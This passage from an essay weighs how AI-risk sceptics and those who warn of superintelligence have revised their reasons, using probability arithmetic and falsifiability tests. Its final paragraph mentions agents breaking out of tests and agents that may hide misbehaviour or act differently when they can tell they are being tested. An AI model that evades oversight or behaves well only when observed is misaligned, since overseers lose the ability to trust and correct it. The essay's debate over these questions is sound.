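Hardly anyone on this list still says superintelligence is centuries away. That change is to their credit, because people should drop a reason when the evidence turns against it. They also did not invent all of their newer reasons to rescue an old conclusion. In early 2016, LeCun was already comparing AI to a car without brakes and saying that existing methods lacked something important.

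Researchers who lose a reason for dismissing a risk should become somewhat less confident in dismissing it. Suppose that in 2015 someone saw a 20% chance of superhuman AI this century and a 1% chance that engineers would then fail to control it. That makes the risk 0.2%. If they now see an 80% chance of superhuman AI and trust engineers as much as before, the risk is 0.8%. This is still small enough for them to think that other people exaggerate, but it is four times the earlier figure. Ng's own method of multiplying the probabilities of each step leads to the same result, yet neither he nor LeCun seems to have announced such an increase.

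LeCun could reply that good engineering was always enough to settle the question, whatever the date. His confidence that people are safe would then depend entirely on the engineering, and his arguments about what language models lack would add nothing to it. But he himself called the containment at one of the leading companies horribly designed.

The argument that people warn of the risk out of self-interest has grown the most, and LeCun has struggled to make it consistently. In May 2026 he said that chief executives have a vested interest in talking up the power of their products. In October he told Forlini that their warnings were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both claims could be true if the executives are bad at marketing, but the more the warnings hurt the companies, the less self-interest explains them. LeCun also called Anthropic's chief executive "deluded",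 which implies that the executive believes what he says.

The sceptics also differ in how easily anyone could show that they are wrong. Brooks gave dates, and Ng gave figures that an official could revise. LeCun's claim that pure language models won't reach human level is testable in principle. But developers keep adding search and other parts, so he could always say that whatever succeeds isn't a pure language model. It is hard to think of any evidence that would count against calling something science fiction.

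### The same question for those who warn

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that two well-known warnings of that year, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still rest on Good and Bostrom's chain of reasoning, from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. The outline is fair, but one link has changed. In 2014 Bostrom thought crude goals, such as computing digits of pi, would be the easiest to build in. Language models have since learnt a good deal about human welfare from ordinary text, but nobody has found a way to build a precise goal of any kind into them. People who warn of the risk now argue instead, as Bengio did in September 2026, that training produces goals nobody chose, so they too have kept their conclusion while changing a reason for it.

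These researchers have a partial defence. Bostrom never claimed that a superintelligence would fail to understand people, only that it might not care. Bengio also makes a testable prediction that misbehaviour will get worse under current training methods. But anyone who once relied on the assumption that an AI would most easily end up with crude goals should also have become a little less worried when that turned out to be wrong, and a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves little room for that.

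Predictions with dates are another test. Gary Marcus, who accepts that AI poses many real risks, objected when Jacob Coxon said on television that humanity might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about that scenario. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, people who expected one by then should lower their estimate of the danger as well as move the date. If they only move the date, they will be doing what critics accuse Ng of doing.

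They are also tempted to count all behaviour as evidence for their side, treating an agent that breaks out of a test as dangerous and one that behaves well as possibly hiding something. Bostrom gave a good reason to distrust good behaviour, but someone who would never be reassured by it can't learn anything from watching these systems. It would be fairer to say in advance what would reassure them, such as several generations of more capable agents that keep to the rules when researchers have good evidence that the agents can't tell they are being tested.
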